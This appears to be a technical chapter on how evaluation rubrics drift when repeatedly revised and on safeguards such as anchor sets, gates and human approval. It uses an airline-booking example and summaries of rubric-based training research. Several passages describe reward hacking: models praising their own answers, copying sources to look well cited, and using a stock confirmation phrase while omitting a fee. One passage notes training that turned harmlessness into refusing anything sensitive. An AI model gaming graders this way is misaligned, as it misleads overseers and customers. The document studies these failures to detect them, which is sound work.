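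## How a rubric drifts when it is revised repeatedly

A rubric drifts when revisions move the judge's verdicts further from what people want, which can happen even if people's standards stay the same. The airline will keep revising its rubric as new conversations arrive, and each revision can change which conversations pass.

### Defining rubric drift

To blame the rubric for a change, the airline has to hold everything else still. Let D be a fixed set of transcripts, H the labels people gave them and J the judge. A(R) is the agreement, for example Cohen's kappa, between H and the verdicts J returns on D when it applies rubric R. The drift from version t to version t + 1 is the fall in that agreement:

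drift = A(Rₜ) − A(Rₜ₊₁)

A judge's verdicts vary a little between runs, so a fall in kappa after a revision counts only if it exceeds that variation. But five revisions that each lower kappa by 0.03 lower it by 0.15 in total, even if each fall looks like noise.

The airline's price criterion can show how this happens. The assistant submitted bookings in 90 of the 200 conversations, and in nine of those the customer had not agreed to the full price. Suppose a model revises the criterion three times and the same judge applies every version to the same 90 bookings:

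| Version | Criterion | Bad bookings caught (of 9) | Good bookings failed (of 81) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant confirms the price before booking: it states the total with all fees and waits for the customer to agree | 8 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 2 | Before booking, the assistant gives the full total, fees included, and gets the customer's agreement | 8 | 1 | 0.88 |
| 3 | The assistant confirms the price and travel details before booking | 6 | 3 | 0.63 |
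| 4 | The assistant uses a price-confirmation phrase, such as "Just to confirm, your total is", before booking | 3 | 12 | 0.14 |

Version 4 fails bookings where the assistant got the customer's agreement in different words, and passes ones where it used the phrase but left out the baggage fee or booked without waiting for an answer. The judge still agrees with the staff on 80% of the bookings, because most bookings are good.

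The change from version 1 to version 2 is a harmless rewording because the verdicts stayed the same. An editor can't tell that from the sentences alone. In their survey of rubrics, Chen and colleagues cite evidence that judges' verdicts shift systematically with a rubric's wording, so two sentences that look equivalent to a person can still lead to different verdicts.

A justified update can look like drift. If the airline decides that customers must also agree to the cancellation terms, a criterion that includes the terms will disagree with the old labels, and kappa will fall because those labels are out of date. Staff should relabel the 90 bookings under the new policy and compare both versions of the criterion with the new labels. The same applies when reviewers' standards have changed. People have to decide on the change before the rubric is edited, because if the airline relabelled the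 bookings to match an edited rubric, it would never find any drift.

The choice of transcripts also matters. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that rubric edits can preserve a judge's agreement with a fixed reference on a benchmark while agreement falls on other data.

### The case for revising

Freezing the rubric would prevent drift, but a frozen rubric gradually becomes less useful. Once the assistant always quotes the right total, a criterion about the total no longer separates good conversations from bad ones. This matters even more when the rubric's scores are used to train a model. GRPO, a common training method, compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same request. If all eight answers in a group earn two points for a criterion, the average also rises by two, so the model learns nothing from that criterion.

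Models in training also learn ways to score well that the rubric's author didn't foresee. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* describes "self-praising", in which a model learns to say that its advice is the most relevant, and the judge often accepts this claim. An author who had never seen this behaviour probably wouldn't write a criterion against it.

There is also a mathematical argument. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove a limit on any finite list of criteria. Each criterion c gives a conversation a number, and a rubric's score is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant. For any such list, there is some standard of quality R that has zero correlation with every possible weighted sum. The best prediction of R is then its own average, whatever the weights:

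minimum of E[(R − α₁c₁ − … − αₙcₙ − β)²] = Var(R)

The proof treats each criterion as a direction in the space of all possible ways to score conversations. A finite list of criteria covers only part of that space, so a standard can exist at right angles to all of them.

A small example makes this concrete. An airline records whether the customer asked about an upgrade and whether the assistant offered one. Four kinds of conversation are equally common:

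| Customer asks about an upgrade | Assistant offers one | Good conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes |

Half of the conversations in which the customer asks for an upgrade are good, and so are half of those in which the customer doesn't. The split is the same whether or not the assistant offers one. Neither item predicts quality alone, and no weighting of the two does either. A single conditional criterion, "offers an upgrade if and only if the customer asks", would predict it perfectly.

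The example also shows how limited the result is, because the fixed list failed for lack of the right condition, and a better fixed list would have worked. Gupta and colleagues choose the standard R after they know the list, so the proof guarantees only that the list misses some standard, possibly one that nobody holds. A revised list is also finite, so the proof applies to it too. Gupta and colleagues present the theorem as an insight into how fixed criteria can fail, and say that it doesn't refute the criteria's performance in practice. The survey by Chen and colleagues goes further and infers that a fixed rubric's chance of staying aligned approaches zero as tasks become more diverse, but the theorem contains no such probability.

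The airline still has a modest reason to revise its rubric when it starts selling group bookings, because the old criteria may not track quality there. A revision will help only if it adds information about what people want from group bookings.

### Four systems that revise criteria during training

Several research groups now update the rubric while a model trains on it. In each system, the model writes a group of answers, a judge scores them with the current rubric, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

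OnlineRubrics, the method in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, starts from a human-written rubric for each question. At every step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the current model and one from an earlier version of it. It lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into about eight new criteria with weights. For example, two answers to a question about how to test for carbon dioxide both earn nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, while the other adds an irrelevant remark about solubility in acid. The rubric doesn't cover this difference, and the gap becomes clear only when the answers are compared.

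OnlineRubrics uses the new criteria for one training step, then starts again from the human list the next time the question comes up. Models trained this way did up to 8% better than models trained with the human rubrics alone, including on held-out questions that the judge scored without any of the new criteria.

The paper also gives a formal reason for adding criteria. It divides the true reward into criteria the rubric lists and criteria it leaves out, then bounds the error in the direction of each training step:

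error ≤ (typical size of the model's gradient) × (sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria)

If the missing criteria have weights of 3 and 2, listing the one with weight 3 reduces the bound's second factor from 5 to 2. The derivation assumes that every listed criterion is true and has the right weight, so the bound supports adding only criteria that meet both conditions. By the same reasoning, a false criterion with a weight of 3 could add as much error as the correct one removed.

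In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) train a model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, a language model reads search results for each question and writes criteria that apply throughout. At each training step, it also reads the latest reports and adds positive criteria for useful findings and negative ones for undesirable behaviour. For example, a negative criterion can penalise reports that copy their sources word for word to make the citations look accurate.

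To keep the list short, DR Tulu deletes any added criterion that gives every report the same score. Of the rest, it keeps only those whose scores have the highest standard deviations. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, but this gain also includes the effects of the permanent criteria and of separate rewards for formatting, searching and citing.

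*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write rubrics. At each step, this model writes several rubrics, another model writes several answers, and a judge scores every answer with every rubric. A rubric earns rewards for spreading the answers' scores apart, for covering varied qualities, and for resembling a rubric prepared in advance. The reward for resemblance is meant to stop the writer from drifting towards idiosyncratic criteria. Finally, the answering model revises its answers using the new rubric, which earns another reward if the revised answers score higher on the prepared rubric.

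A second version of EvoRubrics works without a prepared rubric and measures the improvement with the new rubric itself. Version 4 of the airline's criterion shows why that is risky. If two of four answers contain the confirmation phrase, the scores are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the widest spread possible for four yes-or-no scores. After revision all four contain the phrase, and the average rises from 0.5 to 1. The criterion would receive high rewards for separation and for improvement, even though no customer had learned the full price. EvoRubrics without a prepared rubric still produced gains on the paper's benchmarks, but the same judge model scored the answers in training and evaluation, so part of those gains may reflect that judge's preferences.

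*RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trains a small model to write video scripts, changes less of the rubric at a time. It can replace a criterion only when all eight current scripts get full marks on it, and it replaces at most three at once. It keeps all other criteria, including those that every script fails. In one case, all eight scripts covered the elements the user had requested, so that criterion was replaced with one on whether the plot explained its own events. One script's ending accounted for the earlier clues and got full marks, while another revealed that its ghost was a fear of failure, left the supernatural events unexplained and got zero.

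Models trained with RARE averaged 75.8 out of 100 overall on twelve fixed metrics, compared with 72.0 for models trained with the same starting rubrics left unchanged. Replacements that penalised an observed flaw worked better than those that rewarded a desired quality, which reached 74.0. Five students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced them, and the majority preferred RARE's script in 38 pairs and the fixed rubric's in 13.

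| System | What stays fixed | When a criterion goes | What carries over to the next update |
|---|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | The human-written criteria | After one step, if a model added it | No added criteria |
| DR Tulu | The criteria written before training | When its scores vary too little | The added criteria that vary most |
| EvoRubrics | The prepared rubric, in the main version | The writer produces new rubrics at every step | What the rubric writer has learned |
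| RARE | The number of criteria and their maximum points | When all eight scripts get full marks | The replacements |

### What one revision can achieve

RARE's overall results combine thousands of small changes. To isolate the effect of one change, Tian and colleagues ran a separate experiment with a rubric that all scripts of one type share. At the rubric's first revision, they split the training run into two branches. Both branches started from the same model and used the same data in the same order, but one kept the original rubric and the other used the revised one. Both rubrics then stayed fixed for 20 steps.

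GPT-5.4 scored both branches on the twelve fixed metrics every five steps. Averaged over three types of video, the branch with the revised rubric led by 0.12 points after five steps and by 0.79 after 20. Because the metrics never changed, that branch couldn't gain simply by having an easier rubric.

This is good evidence that a revision can improve training, though the effect is small. The experiment has only one pair of branches for each type of video, and GPT-5.4 also wrote the revisions, so its biases may have influenced both the rubric and the scores. The experiment also tests only the first revision in each run, whereas drift is mainly a concern by the tenth or twentieth. Finally, it measures the quality of the scripts, not how well the rubric agrees with people. A revised rubric that concentrates on what the model still gets wrong can be better for training but agree less well with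 people's verdicts on a fixed set of transcripts.

### Criteria that follow the latest failures

A model that revises a rubric from recent conversations will write criteria for the mistakes in those conversations. OnlineRubrics requires this in its prompt, which forbids any new criterion that isn't based on one of the two answers being compared. If both answers leave out a baggage fee, for example, the model can't add a criterion for mentioning it.

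The original criteria may still cover the fee, but they count for less as the list grows. If the airline adds eight criteria to its four and weights all twelve equally, the original four determine only a third of the score. The rubric can drift this way even if all eight additions are sensible.

Limiting the number of criteria can also remove those for rare but serious failures, as CalibratedRubric's selection can. DR Tulu ranks criteria by the standard deviation of their scores, so a yes-or-no criterion that half of the current answers fail (0.5) outranks one that an eighth of them fail (0.33).

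Version 4 of the price criterion came about in a similar way. By the third month, the assistant's good bookings usually opened with "Just to confirm" and its bad ones didn't, so the model had evidence for its edit. But the older transcripts in the fixed set contain many good bookings without the phrase.

The argument for this cause is based mainly on how the systems work, though Tian and colleagues provide a little indirect evidence. When they adapted DR Tulu's method to video scripts, it scored 70.4, compared with 72.0 for a fixed rubric. However, they built the adaptation themselves, and the result doesn't show which part of the method was responsible for the lower score.

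### Merged definitions

Long rubrics cost more to apply, so revisions tend to shorten them. Cemri and colleagues compared 32 of AdaMAST's lists of failure categories before and after their first revision. Of these, 21 became shorter, nine stayed the same length and two became longer.

Removing a duplicate criterion does no harm, but merging criteria that have different conditions for a pass is risky. Version 3 of the airline's criterion combines the price criterion with the one about the date, route and names. The merged wording, "confirms the price and travel details", omits fees and the customer's agreement, though it looks like a fair summary because both criteria involve confirming something. A judge can now pass a booking in which the assistant repeated every name but left out the baggage fee. It can also fail a booking with the right price because of a missing name, which the staff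 had recorded under a different criterion.

Dixit and Hosseini's medical benchmarks show that bundling criteria can change scores considerably. It is reasonable to infer that repeated merging also lowers agreement with people, but the counts from AdaMAST can't confirm this because they record only the length of the lists.

### Retired criteria

RARE replaces a criterion when every current script satisfies it. This loses nothing at first, but later scripts might break the old requirement. To check this for 940 revisions, Tian and colleagues sampled eight new scripts per revision after the first pass through the training data and eight more at the end of training, then graded them on the criteria that RARE had removed.

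The scripts earned 94.3% of the available points after the first pass and 95.7% at the end, so the model mostly kept meeting the old requirements. But all eight scripts got full marks in only 56.0% of cases after the first pass and 66.3% at the end, down from 100% when RARE removed the criteria. So in many cases the old criteria would have separated good scripts from bad ones again.

Some of that fall is due to luck. If a script has a 95% chance of meeting a criterion, all eight scripts in a group will meet it about 66% of the time (0.95⁸), and RARE will sometimes retire the criterion after one such group. This happens more often with smaller groups. When Tian and colleagues checked random sets of four scripts from each group, all four had full marks in 13.2% of the checks even though one of the other scripts in the group did not. The figures show that scripts could still fail the retired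 criteria. Showing that retiring them made the model worse would require comparing it with a model trained with those criteria still in place.

The same question arises for AdaMAST, which revised its list of categories over a longer run. Cemri and colleagues used the categories to guide a program that repeatedly rewrote an agent for olympiad mathematics. Whenever the agent's scores stalled, AdaMAST could revise the list against recent transcripts. It did so at rounds 29, 78 and 92 of 97, and the list shrank from 36 categories to 16.

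There are good reasons to see this as progress, since a category is mostly unnecessary once the agent has stopped making the mistake it describes. By round 92, 12 of the 28 categories in use midway through the run no longer appeared in the transcripts, and the severity-weighted total of failures had fallen by 23%. The agent's accuracy on 655 held-out problems rose from 84.6% to 91.9%. Incorrect formatting was the main failure on 16 of those problems for the original agent and on none for the final one.

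The agent also failed in new ways. In eight problems, the final agent's main failure was that its checking component gave a wrong final answer, which was never the original agent's main failure. A list of failure types fixed at the start might have had no suitable category for this.

But a shorter list can also hide failures. The judge that compared the agents used the final list, so a failure whose category had been removed could be recorded only under another category, if at all. The counts alone therefore aren't enough to tell whether the fall from 36 to 16 categories was progress or a loss of coverage.

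The airline would face the same uncertainty. After it corrects its fee table, the failure "quotes an outdated baggage price" disappears, and the model that revises the rubric retires the criterion. That is sensible if the assistant now reads fees directly from the billing system. But if somebody still updates the table by hand, the next fee change could bring the failure back, and the rubric would no longer check for it. A system that stores earlier rounds, such as AMARIS, might restore the criterion, but one that uses only current conversations would have to rediscover the failure.

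### Models that approve one another's edits

In many of these systems, one model writes a criterion and another decides whether it works. DR Tulu uses GPT-4.1 to write criteria and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini to apply them. AdaMAST accepts a revised list when four models apply it consistently.

A consistency test would favour the worst version of the airline's criterion, because any two models can agree on whether a conversation contains "Just to confirm, your total is". Under version 1, they must judge whether the total included every fee and whether "OK, and can I have a window seat?" counts as agreement. They would disagree more often, so version 1 might fail the test even though it is much closer to what the staff want.

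Cemri and colleagues used four models to label the TRAIL transcripts, which software engineers had also labelled. After the models discussed their labels, kappa for broad areas of failure averaged 0.74 between pairs of models but only 0.65 between a single model and the engineers. The models' agreement with one another therefore overstated their agreement with people. The gap doesn't prove that the models share blind spots, because the discussion probably brought their labels closer together.

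Choosing models from different companies does not reliably solve the problem. A mixed panel agreed with the engineers more than four copies of GPT-5.4 did when one model's report was enough to count a failure, but less when two models had to report it. These experiments concern labels for transcripts. Models may plausibly also approve one another's bad edits to a rubric, but that is an extrapolation.

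### Learning the rubric's wording

If the airline trains its assistant on version 4's scores, the assistant will learn to say "Just to confirm, your total is $240" before every booking, even when it later adds a $60 baggage fee. Researchers have observed this kind of behaviour, including self-praise and the copied passages that DR Tulu's negative criteria penalise.

The rubric now works less well on new conversations, but the fixed set can't reveal this because the assistant's new habit doesn't affect the transcripts in it. The rubric's agreement with the staff on those transcripts stays the same, so this is not yet drift by the definition above.

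The habit can make the rubric drift at the next revision. If the model that revises the rubric treats the judge's scores as a measure of quality, it will find the phrase in every high-scoring booking and may write it more firmly into the criterion. The rubric then rewards the assistant even more for using the phrase. Each step of this loop is plausible, but the studies of self-praising and copying document only the first step, in which a model learns what the judge rewards.

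The staff can break the loop by grading bookings themselves. They would mark a booking as bad if the customer had to pay an unexpected fee, whatever the assistant said beforehand. The model could then compare good and bad bookings, find that the phrase appears in both, and restore the requirement that the customer agree to the full price.

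## Detecting and limiting rubric drift

The airline can catch drift early by grading a fixed set of staff-labelled conversations, called the anchor set, with every version of its rubric and comparing the verdicts with the labels. This shows how an edit changed the grading, but the airline also needs to label recent conversations to check how well the rubric handles them.

### The measurement procedure

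The airline could check each new version of the rubric in four steps:

1. Staff grade a random sample of 200 conversations, both overall and on each criterion. The model that writes the rubric never sees these conversations or their labels.
2. Whenever the rubric changes, the judge grades the anchor set with the new version. The judge's model, prompt and settings stay the same.
3. Every month, staff grade 50 recent conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge grades them too, with both the old and the new rubric.
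4. Before adopting the new version, the airline compares the judge's agreement with staff on both sets.

The 200 conversations used for the first rubric are unsuitable as an anchor set because the model read 60 of them to find its failure categories.

Providers retire models, so the airline will eventually have to change its judge. The old and new judges should then grade the anchor set with the same rubric, or the airline may mistake differences caused by the new judge for a change in the rubric. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, recommends "version-locked" evaluation for similar reasons.

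Testing the rubric on old and new conversations reveals different problems. If the airline used only new ones and agreement fell from 88% in June to 80% in July, the cause could be the edited rubric or a rush of unusual requests. The anchor set's conversations and labels don't change, so a drop in agreement there can't come from unusual requests. But the anchor set alone would miss new assistant behaviour, such as the confirmation phrase it learned to use.

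The monthly labels are needed even when nobody edits the rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which the rubric's wording stayed the same, but training changed what "harmlessness" meant in practice from avoiding harm to refusing anything that looked sensitive. An anchor set could not reveal this change either.

The staff's standards can also change. Mixing ten anchor conversations into each monthly batch would help detect this, much as the repeated control did in the study of research ideas.

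### Separating the rubric's effect from the assistant's

Suppose the airline updates its assistant and its rubric in the same month, and the reported pass rate rises from 70% to 80%. To find out why, it has the judge apply both rubrics to both assistants' conversations:

| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Old rubric | 70% | 72% |
| New rubric | 78% | 80% |

total change = rubric's effect + assistant's effect = (78 − 70) + (80 − 78) = 8 + 2

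Eight of the ten points come from the rubric. The assistant improved by only two points, whichever rubric the judge uses.

The new rubric may not raise the pass rate equally on the old and new conversations. If it passed 86% of the new assistant's conversations, it would add 8 points on the old conversations and 14 on the new ones. That could happen if the assistant had learned a phrase that the new rubric rewards. The airline should then report both figures and read some of the conversations that only the new rubric passes.

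The table doesn't show which rubric is right. The new one may have dropped an unfair requirement, or it may have stopped checking for baggage fees. If staff pass 71% of the old assistant's conversations and 73% of the new one's, the new rubric is too lenient by about 7 points. Matching pass rates wouldn't prove the old rubric right, because it could still pass the wrong conversations, so the airline has to compare the rubric's verdict with the staff's on each conversation.

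### How small a drift the airline can see

If the judge agrees with staff on 85% of 200 conversations, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 / 200) ≈ 0.05

Agreement on all such conversations could plausibly lie between 80% and 90%, so a fall of two or three points would be hard to distinguish from chance. Staff would have to label about 1,225 conversations to reduce the margin of error to 2 points.

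Comparing two rubrics on the same conversations is more sensitive, because only the changed verdicts matter. Asgari and colleagues use McNemar's test, which checks whether the changes favour one direction more than coin tosses would. For example, an edit might change ten of the judge's verdicts on the anchor set. If nine become wrong and one becomes right, agreement falls by 4 points, and coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 2% of the time. If eight become wrong and two become right, agreement falls by 3 points, but coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven 11% of the time, so the evidence of drift is weak.

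Some verdicts change even when nobody has edited the rubric. When Asgari and colleagues' judge graded the same reports again with the same rubric, up to 3.2% of its answers to individual checks changed. At that rate, four criteria applied to 200 conversations would produce about 25 changed answers out of 800. The airline should therefore run the old rubric twice before it tests a new one.

### Splitting results by criterion and severity

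A stable average can hide a large change in one criterion. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, scored emotional-support conversations on nine qualities, each from 1 to 10. Between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the average fell by only 0.32, but the score for knowing when not to give advice fell by 2.44, so the other eight hardly changed on average.

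Huang and colleagues also regraded the same responses with a revised rubric of eleven qualities. The fall was 2.53 this time, so it didn't depend on which version they used. But they had no human labels for these qualities, and both versions could be wrong in the same way.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in a total score. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay markers became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The combined effect was less than one point on tests with score ranges of 432 to 582 points. The report comes from a company that scores tests, but the airline can also use its distinction between traits and totals.

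The airline should report results separately for the conversations it edited to contain serious failures, because such failures are rare. If two of the 200 anchor conversations involve cancelling the wrong person's ticket and a new rubric misses both, overall agreement falls by only one percentage point. Averages can also understate how badly a model-written rubric handles serious cases. RubricBench found that rubric quality mattered most on safety requests, where accuracy was about 25–30% with model-written rubrics and over 90% with human ones.

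Smaller groups give less precise results. With only 20 conversations for a criterion, the margin of error around 85% agreement is about 16 points. Ten independent criteria, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, will produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. If agreement falls on a single criterion, it is therefore worth reading the changed verdicts before reversing an edit.

### How exam boards check their markers

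Testing organisations face the same problem when they use a question, called an anchor item, in two versions of a test. If students do better on the new version but no better on the anchor item, the new version was probably easier.

This works only if the marking stays constant, which is hard to guarantee for essays. Liao et al., in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test*, studied anchor items that included written answers. Linking two test versions without rescoring the old answers produced large errors. With rescoring, one marker per answer did about as well as two, so using a single marker could reduce the cost.

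Trend scoring, in which current markers rescore old answers, is the closest equivalent to regrading an anchor set. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, note that the same issues arise when one automated scoring system replaces another. They also warn that how an organisation selects the old answers can create the appearance of drift.

The airline's two reviewers each marked 60 of the 200 conversations as bad, so neither was stricter overall. But they disagreed on individual conversations. The second reviewer marked as good 14 of the 60 that the first had marked bad, and marked as bad 14 of the 140 that the first had marked good. Suppose the airline has the second reviewer rescore all 60 conversations the first marked bad but only 60 of those the first marked good, to get an even mix. At the same rates, 14 grades change from bad to good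 and only 6 from good to bad. The share of bad grades falls from 50% to 43%, so the second reviewer wrongly looks more lenient.

The airline can correct the average by weighting the two groups back to their original shares. Of the original bad conversations, 46 of 60 stay bad, and 6 of the 60 good ones become bad:

0.3 × 46/60 + 0.7 × 6/60 = 0.30

The result matches the original 30%. But Donoghue, McClellan and Hess caution in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) that the usual significance tests may still be unreliable after this correction. Donoghue and Sgammato recommend comparing scores separately for each original grade, using a second set of ratings from the first occasion as the baseline. In their simulations, tests built this way detected drift well and gave few false alarms.

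Exam researchers also test their methods by creating drift on purpose. In *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, ten people marked 134 essays over four days. The researchers recruited five more people to mark with deliberate biases, telling one to become stricter each day and another more lenient. The airline could do the same by running the "price-confirmation phrase" criterion through its procedure and checking that the alarm goes off.

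### What happens when a model reviews its own rubric

Asgari and colleagues ran the most direct test of safeguards against rubric drift, using their invented computer systems and security reports. Each report must pass every check. A Claude model revised each rubric four times without human labels, looking for ambiguous wording and for flaws that no check would catch.

The experiment started from two rubrics. A researcher had written the first. When Claude Opus revised it, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6% in one run and 11% in another, mostly because Opus also required advice on fixing the problems. A model had written the second, and an earlier revision had improved it using 36 labelled reports. It had gained an open-ended check for any other real weakness in the system. Opus deleted that check in nearly every case, once calling it vague, and the share of unexpected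 omissions the rubric caught fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in the other.

Across all the revisions on these systems, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flawed report that no other check caught, and only two had wrongly failed a correct one. Allowing the model only to delete or merge checks prevented the damage, but keeping the number of checks fixed did not. On a set of conversation summaries, however, the delete-or-merge rule still lowered the share of correct summaries passed from 78% to 71%.

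The researchers then tried four gates that accept or reject revisions. The regression gate rejects a whole revision if it clearly worsens results on labelled reports. The freeze protects any check that came from a person or human labels, and blocks new checks that fail more than half of all reports.

The third gate uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players. Here the checks are the players. If a report fails k checks, each of those checks gets an equal share:

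share of each failed check = 1/k

If the checks are added to an empty rubric in random order, the verdict turns to "fail" when the first of the k failed checks is added. Each failed check is equally likely to come first, so each gets a 1/k share. That share counts as credit on a flawed report and as blame on a correct one. If an airline conversation with a hidden fee fails only the check on price, that check gets full credit, and deleting it would let the conversation pass. The gate blocks such deletions, along with any new check that fails a correct report.

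The fourth gate combines the freeze with the Shapley rules. The table gives the worst results reported for ten series of revisions. The first row covers all twelve systems, while the gated results come from eight whose reports the regression gate had not used.

| Gate | Correct reports passed, from the researcher's rubric | Unexpected omissions caught, from the label-taught rubric |
|---|---|---|
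| None | 6% | 8% |
| Regression | 71% | 100% |
| Freeze | 83% | 100% |
| Shapley | 83% | 25% |
| Freeze and Shapley | 92% | 100% |

The regression gate rejected every revision in nine of the ten series. In the tenth, it accepted one that changed no verdict on the labelled reports but lowered the pass rate for correct reports outside that set from 96% to 71%. The Shapley gate couldn't protect the open-ended check because each system had only one report with an unexpected omission, and the method ignores a report's own label when grading it. A check that receives no credit may have had no labelled failure to catch, so Asgari and colleagues advise keeping at least two labelled examples of every rare flaw.

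The combined gate kept nine of the ten series within 5 points of where they started. It failed once, when a model rewrote a protected check so heavily that the program treated it as new.

Freezing checks can also prevent a rubric from improving. On answers drawn from source documents, one series under the Shapley gate alone raised the pass rate for faithful answers from 71% to 86% and caught slightly more unfaithful ones. With the freeze added, both figures stayed at their starting levels.

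These results are strong evidence that an unsupervised review can ruin a rubric, but weaker evidence about the gates, because the samples are small and all the judges and revisers are Claude models. The experiment also covers only one cause of drift. The airline's model revises its rubric after reading new conversations, so its criteria could shift to follow the latest failures, and nobody has yet tested the gates on that kind of drift.

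Tests written by a model cannot replace human labels. Asgari and colleagues had a model write its own test reports, and the judge's verdicts matched the intended ones on at least 71 of 72. But the rubric passed only 6% of the correct reports, because the model had written its tests to the same mistaken standard as the rubric.

### A permanent core beside changeable criteria

A freeze can be part of the design from the start. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AMARIS*, describe a system that revises a rubric while a model trains on it. Some criteria are permanent, and the updating model can't change their text. It can create, reword, reweight, merge, split or delete the rest. (The paper calls the permanent criteria an "Anchor Rubric Set", but these are criteria, not labelled transcripts.)

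At each rubric update in AMARIS, one model diagnoses problems in individual answers and another summarises those that recur. AMARIS then searches its memory for recent summaries and similar past cases. The updating model uses these to decide whether to repair a flaw in the rubric, raise its standard or leave it unchanged. It then stores its edits, the history it consulted and the lessons for later updates.

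A medical example shows why the record is useful. A model had refused to say whether a patient who missed a dose of amoxicillin should double the next one. The memory showed that an earlier penalty on refusals had led to overly direct answers about risky doses. Instead of penalising all refusals again, AMARIS penalised them only when the question was harmless and the answer offered no next steps or reason. AutoTraceGT also logs its reasons, but a log prevents repeated mistakes only if a person or program consults it.

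Wu and colleagues trained models with four kinds of rubric to see where the benefit came from. The table gives the models' scores on GPQA-Diamond (a set of science questions) and HealthBench (a medical benchmark).

| Rubric used in training | Science | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| First version, frozen | 38.9 | 33.7 |
| Revised without memory | 39.1 | 33.9 |
| Final AMARIS version, frozen from the start | 40.9 | 35.5 |
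| Revised with memory | 41.2 | 35.5 |

Revising without memory helped very little. Most of the gain came from AMARIS's final criteria, and continuing to revise them added almost nothing. This suggests that the airline could revise its rubric intensively for a while and then rarely change it.

With memory, AMARIS also reversed fewer edits within eight steps (75, compared with 118 without it). Fewer reversals make the rubric more stable, but they don't show that it stayed close to what people want. The airline's price criterion moved steadily in the wrong direction without any reversals. Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare the rubrics' quality and didn't measure agreement with human labels.

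The AMARIS paper also reports no test without the permanent core, so we can't tell how much the core contributed. In a published chemistry example, the permanent criterion gives 1 point for a correct answer, while a changeable one gives 3.5 points for a single complete final-answer block. A wrong answer with that block could therefore outscore a correct answer without it. The airline should protect the weight of its core criteria as well as their wording, for instance by making the price criterion a gate.

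The changeable part of the rubric can also shift away from basic requirements. Over the training runs, the average number of changeable criteria about correctness fell from about 6 to 4, and about safety from 4 to 2, while the number giving bonuses for optional qualities rose from 1 to more than 6. That may be sensible once a model has mastered the basics, but it leaves more of the checking for correctness and safety to the permanent criteria.

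### Human approval, retired criteria and second judges

A person can approve every changed definition before it takes effect. The approver should see the conversations whose verdicts changed as well as the new wording, because a harmful edit can look harmless. *RubricArmor* (2026) shows its reviewer the same answer graded with the old and new criteria, and the reviewer has to reject changes that would exclude valid answers. That reviewer is a language model, but the airline could give the job to a member of staff.

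Having people approve each edit is practical for an airline that changes a few criteria a month. AMARIS made 3,480 edits in 1,200 updates, which would take 290 hours to approve at five minutes per edit. AutoLibra leaves old definitions unchanged, which reduces this work because people need to check only the additions.

Experts can also make definitions easier to apply. *LH-Bench* (2026) replaced eight model-written criteria for agents that turn designs into code with four written by experts, and kappa between judges rose by 0.15. The experts' criteria cover things a judge can find in the transcript, such as whether the agent created a certain file before writing components. The two versions also differ in length and structure, and kappa measures only agreement between judges, so the comparison doesn't show that expert approval prevents drift.

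Retired criteria can stay in use as regression tests. The judge would still apply them to the anchor set and the monthly sample, but they wouldn't count towards the score. If the airline's assistant started quoting outdated baggage prices again, the judge would flag it under the old criterion. In the video script study, scripts sometimes failed retired criteria later in training, which gives some reason to keep checking them, but the study didn't test this safeguard.

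A second judge from another company can show whether a result depends on one model's preferences. *Autorubric* (2026) compared expert-written instructions for reviewing papers with a version revised by Gemini. When Gemini graded the reviews, the revised version scored slightly higher than the experts' (0.85 against 0.82). When a GPT model graded a new set of reviews, the experts' version scored higher (0.78 against 0.74). The differences are small, and the comparison used only ten papers. Huang and colleagues found that judges from different families varied about 15 times as much as repeated runs of one judge, so adding a judge from another family is likely to reveal more than running the same judge again. The main judge should still stay fixed so that scores remain comparable over time.

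| Safeguard | Main cost | Evidence against rubric drift |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test on human labels | Labelling; useful edits may go with harmful ones | Tested directly; misses drift outside the labelled cases |
| Freezing criteria from people | Outdated or imperfect criteria stay | Tested directly; works better with the Shapley rules |
| Allowing only deletions and merges | No criteria for new failures | Tested directly; merging did some harm on one dataset |
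| Memory of past edits | More computing | Fewer reversals; no comparison with human labels |
| Human approval | Staff time | Not tested |
| Retired criteria as tests | More judge calls | Not tested |
| Judges from several families | More judge calls and disagreements to settle | Not tested |
| Rescoring old answers | Markers' time | Borrowed from exams, where it detects drift in markers |

### Anchor sets that age or leak

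An anchor set works only if the rubric writer hasn't used it to improve the rubric. In an experiment with conversation summaries, Asgari and colleagues used 46 labelled summaries to improve a rubric, then used the same 46 in the regression gate that checked later revisions. On those summaries, a harmful revision passed only one fewer correct summary, so the gate accepted it. On 100 other summaries, the share of correct summaries that passed fell from 78% to 59%. The airline therefore needs separate sets of labelled examples for writing the rubric and for testing it.

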